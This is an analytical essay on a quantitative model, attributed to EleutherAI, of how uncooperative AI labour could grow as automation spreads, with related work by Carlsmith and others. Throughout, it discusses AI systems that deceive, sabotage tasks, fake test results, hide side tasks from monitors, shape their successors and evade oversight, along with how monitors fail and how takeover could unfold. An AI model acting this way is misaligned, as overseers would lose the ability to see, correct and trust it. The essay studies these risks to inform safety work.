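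Uncooperative behaviour arises in two ways. People and cooperative AI systems produce some of it by accident, such as by rewarding a system for results it faked. EleutherAI calls this leakage and puts it at 6.2% of what cooperative labour produces. Uncooperative labour also propagates itself, either because new systems inherit much from the training of old ones or because a system deliberately shapes its successor. The central estimate assumes that it propagates itself as well as cooperative labour does. The model includes only accidents that make systems less cooperative, on the reasoning that neglect seldom makes them more so.

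People and cooperative AI systems also build monitors and audits, and fix the problems these reveal. Meanwhile new kinds of failure appear as AI takes on more work, and uncooperative systems develop ways to hide. The model keeps three running totals: *b* for misbehaviour that developers have documented but not fixed, *s* for misbehaviour they have fixed, and *e* for what they can't see. Two quantities follow:

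observed share = (b + s) / (b + s + e)

repaired share = s / (b + s + e).

Developers can measure misbehaviour only within the observed share, and only the repaired share holds it back. Both *b* and *s* need constant renewal, because old fixes cover a smaller part of the work as automation grows. With a repair rate of ρ, fixes accumulate at ρ*b* and growth dilutes them at a rate of *s*. At a steady state the two are equal, so *s* = ρ*b*, and the fixed part of what developers observe is

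ρ / (1 + ρ) = 1.27 / 2.27 ≈ 56%.

If overseers observe half of all misbehaviour, they repair about 28% of the total. Out of 100 uncooperative tasks, they would have fixes for 28, know about another 22 that they haven't fixed, and miss 50. Even with instant repair, they could fix at most 50.

### Why the share rises as human labour shrinks

Repairs act on leakage and on self-propagation alike. If *R* is the repaired share, *L* the leakage, *q* the uncooperative share of AI labour and *k* the strength of its propagation (1 in the central estimate), then new uncooperative labour amounts to

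U = (1 − R)(L + kq).

Dividing *U* by the total new labour, *F*, gives the level towards which *q* moves.

EleutherAI starts *q*, the uncooperative share of AI labour, at 5%. The 5.95 units of human and cooperative AI labour then leak 0.37 units of uncooperative labour, and self-propagation adds 0.05. Repairs remove 28% of this total, leaving 0.30 units. The amount of new labour, *F*, is about 5.9 units, slightly less than the original six because some repairs, such as blocking an output, discard work. About 5.1% of the new labour is uncooperative, so *q* hardly changes.

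Now suppose AI labour has grown so much that human labour is negligible. With *q* still at 5%, leakage is 0.059 and self-propagation is again 0.05. After repairs, 0.078 of the 0.98 units of new labour are uncooperative, or about 8%, so *q* rises. This happens without anyone becoming more careless, because the same amount of self-propagation is now added to one unit of labour instead of six.

### Automation as the clock

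The model has no dates in it. One unit of its time passes whenever AI labour grows by a factor of *e* ≈ 2.72, or about 1.44 doublings. If Λ is the general pace of development, the uncooperative share changes each month by Λ(*U* − *qF*), while AI labour grows at a rate of Λ*F*. Dividing the first by the second gives

U/F − q,

and the pace cancels out. EleutherAI multiplies the result by 1.75, because developers also replace old systems, but this affects only how quickly the share settles. Fast and slow automation pass through the same states in the same order. The model can therefore avoid the question of how strongly AI research feeds on itself.

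EleutherAI's model still depends partly on the speed of AI progress, because its repair rate is based on calendar time. In five recent Anthropic model cards, the reports that accompany a new model, scores for known kinds of misbehaviour fell halfway to the minimum about every four months. EleutherAI assumes that AI labour doubles every five months, and dividing this doubling time by the halving time for misbehaviour gives a repair rate of about 1.27. If AI labour doubled every three months and repair times stayed the same, the rate would be 0.75, and developers would fix 43% of the misbehaviour they observe instead of 56%. EleutherAI reports that a repair rate below its central value tips the model into full takeover. The speed of AI progress could therefore decide the outcome if repair depends on people or on tests that can't be sped up.

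### A plateau at 25%

On the central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25% of AI labour. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high-risk, a line it calls somewhat arbitrary. Any one of these changes would keep the share below it:

| What changes | Central estimate | Needed to stay below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from cooperative AI | 6.2% | Below about 3% |
| Self-propagation, relative to cooperative labour | Equal | About 30% weaker |
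| Detection, relative to evasion | Evasion ahead by 2 to 1 | About 3 times as much detection |
| Speed of repair | 1.27 | About 6 times as fast |

EleutherAI regards the first two mainly as facts about the world that aren't yet known, whereas developers can pay for more detection and repair. Repair has sharply diminishing returns, and no matter how fast it gets, it can't bring the share below about 8%, because developers can fix only what they have observed.

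In the long run, the share ends up in the same place even if people leak less or AI systems begin with less misbehaviour, because human labour fades out and the continuing rates then determine the share. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a related result with a model of natural selection among AI systems. Once human penalties for misalignment disappear, the population moves towards the fastest-growing type, provided that type is present, regardless of the mix that human control had established.

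The plateau shows how a system can stabilize at an unsafe level. At 25%, the equations give an observed share of about a third and a repaired share of about 19%. Developers would see misbehaviour on about 8% of tasks, and that figure would have stopped rising. If they looked only at the trend, they might conclude that the problem was under control, even though the true rate was three times what they saw.

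Compounding and stabilization are also compatible. Leakage alone can't push the share much above 5%, so every path to 25% requires misbehaviour that leads to more misbehaviour. That growth slows as the cooperative pool, the source of leakage, shrinks. But this balance is easily upset. With leakage at 8.3%, the top of the range that EleutherAI's calibration gives for human labour, the long-run equations have no equilibrium short of complete takeover.

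*Some Simple Economics of AGI* contains a simpler version of the same idea. If *T* is the effort people put into verification and *D* the rate at which AI drifts away from their aims, alignment settles at

T / (T + D).

Alignment settles at 75% when effort is three times the drift, and reaching 90% takes nine times the drift. Without any effort, alignment decays towards zero. Here too, steady oversight keeps alignment at a steady level, but the model doesn't guarantee that this level is high enough.

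### No day on which control is lost

AI labour overtakes human labour after about 2.3 doublings, or roughly a year at EleutherAI's central rate. There is no sudden change in the model at that point. On the central path, the uncooperative share crosses 10% about 1.4 years later, when there is about ten times as much AI labour as human labour. It passes 20% only after AI labour has reached thousands of times the human level, more than five years after the two were equal.

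EleutherAI also ran the model many times, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from its ranges. In 35% of these runs, the share stayed below 10%. Most failures came sooner than on the central path. Among runs that ended above 20%, half had passed 20% by the time AI labour was ten times human labour. The fastest quarter passed it within about five months of AI labour equalling human labour, while the slowest quarter took more than three years.

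The model has no single moment of handover. People gradually do less, and the balance between detection and evasion matters before, during and after the period when AI takes over most of the work. A company that only aims to have its safeguards in order by a particular date would neglect the years that follow. But the transition is gradual partly because the model assumes that the rates stay constant throughout a run.

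EleutherAI modelled a sudden change like the one in *AI 2027*, in which a fairly cooperative generation of AI is followed by a hostile one. It raised leakage to 90% at the switch. The true uncooperative share then rose sharply. Observed misbehaviour also rose for a while, because the new systems needed time to develop ways of hiding. Keeping the uncooperative share to just over 10% under those conditions required a thirtyfold increase in both detection and repair.

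A gradual failure gives a weaker signal. If observed misbehaviour is no higher than today when AI labour equals human labour, the chance of a good outcome rises from 35% to 60%, and if it is higher, the chance falls to 29%. The signal is more informative once there is five times as much AI labour as human labour, when the chances are 79% and 22%. Yet for every good run there was a bad run whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good run's indefinitely, so a low level doesn't rule out a bad outcome.

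### How much the calibration can bear

The starting figure of 5% is the observed misbehaviour rate, 2.5%, divided by the share of misbehaviour that is observed, one half. Some evidence supports the observed rate. OpenAI's monitors found deception rates ranging from about 4.8% for o3 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2, and Google DeepMind's audits found sabotage in 2–3% of simulated coding and research tasks. The DeepMind figure fell to fractions of a percent when the scenarios were made more natural.

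The observed share is closer to a guess. In experiments where AI agents hid side tasks, monitors caught between 30% and 90% of the tasks, depending on what the monitors could see. EleutherAI chose 50% and assumed that the contest between detection and evasion has already settled at that level, which it admits is speculation. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, which makes EleutherAI's assumption look optimistic.

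EleutherAI's weakest assumption is that all of today's misbehaviour is self-propagating, which probably makes its model too pessimistic. Hardly any of it is, since an AI that fakes a test result doesn't usually cause its successor to fake results. EleutherAI expects this to change, and its companion explainer, *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, calls the shift the most important thing to understand. If only a tenth of misbehaviour propagates, the uncooperative share ends near 1.5% instead of 25%. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found that test models that researchers had given a misaligned disposition often passed it on to later sessions. This makes propagation plausible, but it doesn't show how often such a disposition arises or survives the training of a new model.

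Assuming constant rates, by contrast, makes the model too optimistic. Suppose half of the uncooperative labour propagates with a strength of 1.3 and the other half with 0.7, so that the average is 1, as in the central estimate. After one round of reproduction, the stronger half makes up 65% of the pool and the average is 1.09. After two rounds, the average is about 1.17. In the central scenario, a lasting rise to 1.09 would be enough to remove the plateau. Fluctuations also make the outcome worse, because a good spell adds little safety while a bad one may be irreversible. When EleutherAI let leakage and propagation vary by 40%, the proportion of runs that stayed below 10% fell from 35% to 27%, and to 20% when extreme values were more common.

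The model also holds policy constant. If developers saw misbehaviour triple, they would presumably move money and staff from building AI to controlling it, but the equations leave out that response. EleutherAI itself considers the model less informative above 10%. The 25% is best read as what would happen if nobody reacted and the guesses about leakage and propagation were about right. I trust the ordering of the results, for example that detection limits what repair can do, more than any of the percentages.

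EleutherAI lists several predictions and says it has found support for one, that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in an unchanged model. Successive Anthropic model cards do tend to report worse scores for the same model. This is weak support, because almost anyone who believes that audits improve would have predicted it. The judging model and the test scenarios also changed between cards, so the scores could have worsened because the judging model became stricter or the scenarios more provocative. The result doesn't help distinguish a world that settles at 5% from one that settles at 25%.

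Repeating such audits could still provide an estimate of the share of misbehaviour that is observed, which is what the model most lacks. Suppose an audit at release finds misbehaviour on 2.5% of an AI model's tasks, and better audits of the same AI model later level off at 5%. The observed share at release was then 50%. So far EleutherAI has seen the scores rise without levelling off. A more telling prediction is that observed misbehaviour will start to bend upwards as AI does more of the development, unless developers put more effort into detection and repair.

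### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes the same race without equations, as one between two feedback loops. In the first, better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. In the second, AI that is safe to use improves people's ability to handle its successors. The second loop has to outpace the first or restrain it. The best time to try would be what Carlsmith calls a sweet spot, when AI systems can help a great deal with safety but can't yet disempower humanity. That period may never come, or may be too short to be useful.

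Both accounts make safety depend on AI helping to oversee AI, but they treat that help differently. EleutherAI's model assumes that a unit of cooperative AI labour is as good at building monitors as a unit of human labour. EleutherAI reports that changing this assumption matters little, because the model directly sets the long-run balance between detection and evasion, at 50%. Choosing that figure therefore already assumes an answer to Carlsmith's question of whether AI can do this work in a way that people can trust.

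In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith names three obstacles: people may be unable to evaluate the research, the AI systems may be scheming to undermine it, and companies may not give it enough time, computing power and staff. Evaluation is hardest for what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as working out whether a safety argument covers the right dangers, because no score, experiment or proof can show whether the answer is right.

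Carlsmith is still cautiously optimistic because much alignment research is experimental. Researchers can rerun a model thousands of times and look inside it, which biologists cannot do with patients. AI could do a great deal of this work, including experiments on which oversight methods succeed, and the results would make it easier to trust AI with the conceptual research. Even if AI carried out all of the research, people could still watch and step in when they found a problem. That would be closer to the long transition EleutherAI describes than to a single handover.

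Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people could check such work well enough, and they also see a danger in combining its results into one estimate of risk. If five tests each had a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model, and their errors were independent, all five would miss it about three times in 10,000. If the tests shared a flaw that made them always fail together, that would rise to 20% of the time. The true figure would probably lie somewhere in between, and people might not be able to tell where.

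EleutherAI's model does not include this kind of failure, because it assumes that monitoring produced by cooperative labour always improves detection and never creates false confidence. It also gives people no special role, and their contribution fades as AI labour grows. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues that this fading is itself harmful, because staff review only a small part of what agents do, usually after other agents have screened it. Later audits might reveal errors that the screening missed, but by then the agents responsible could have helped build several generations of successors.
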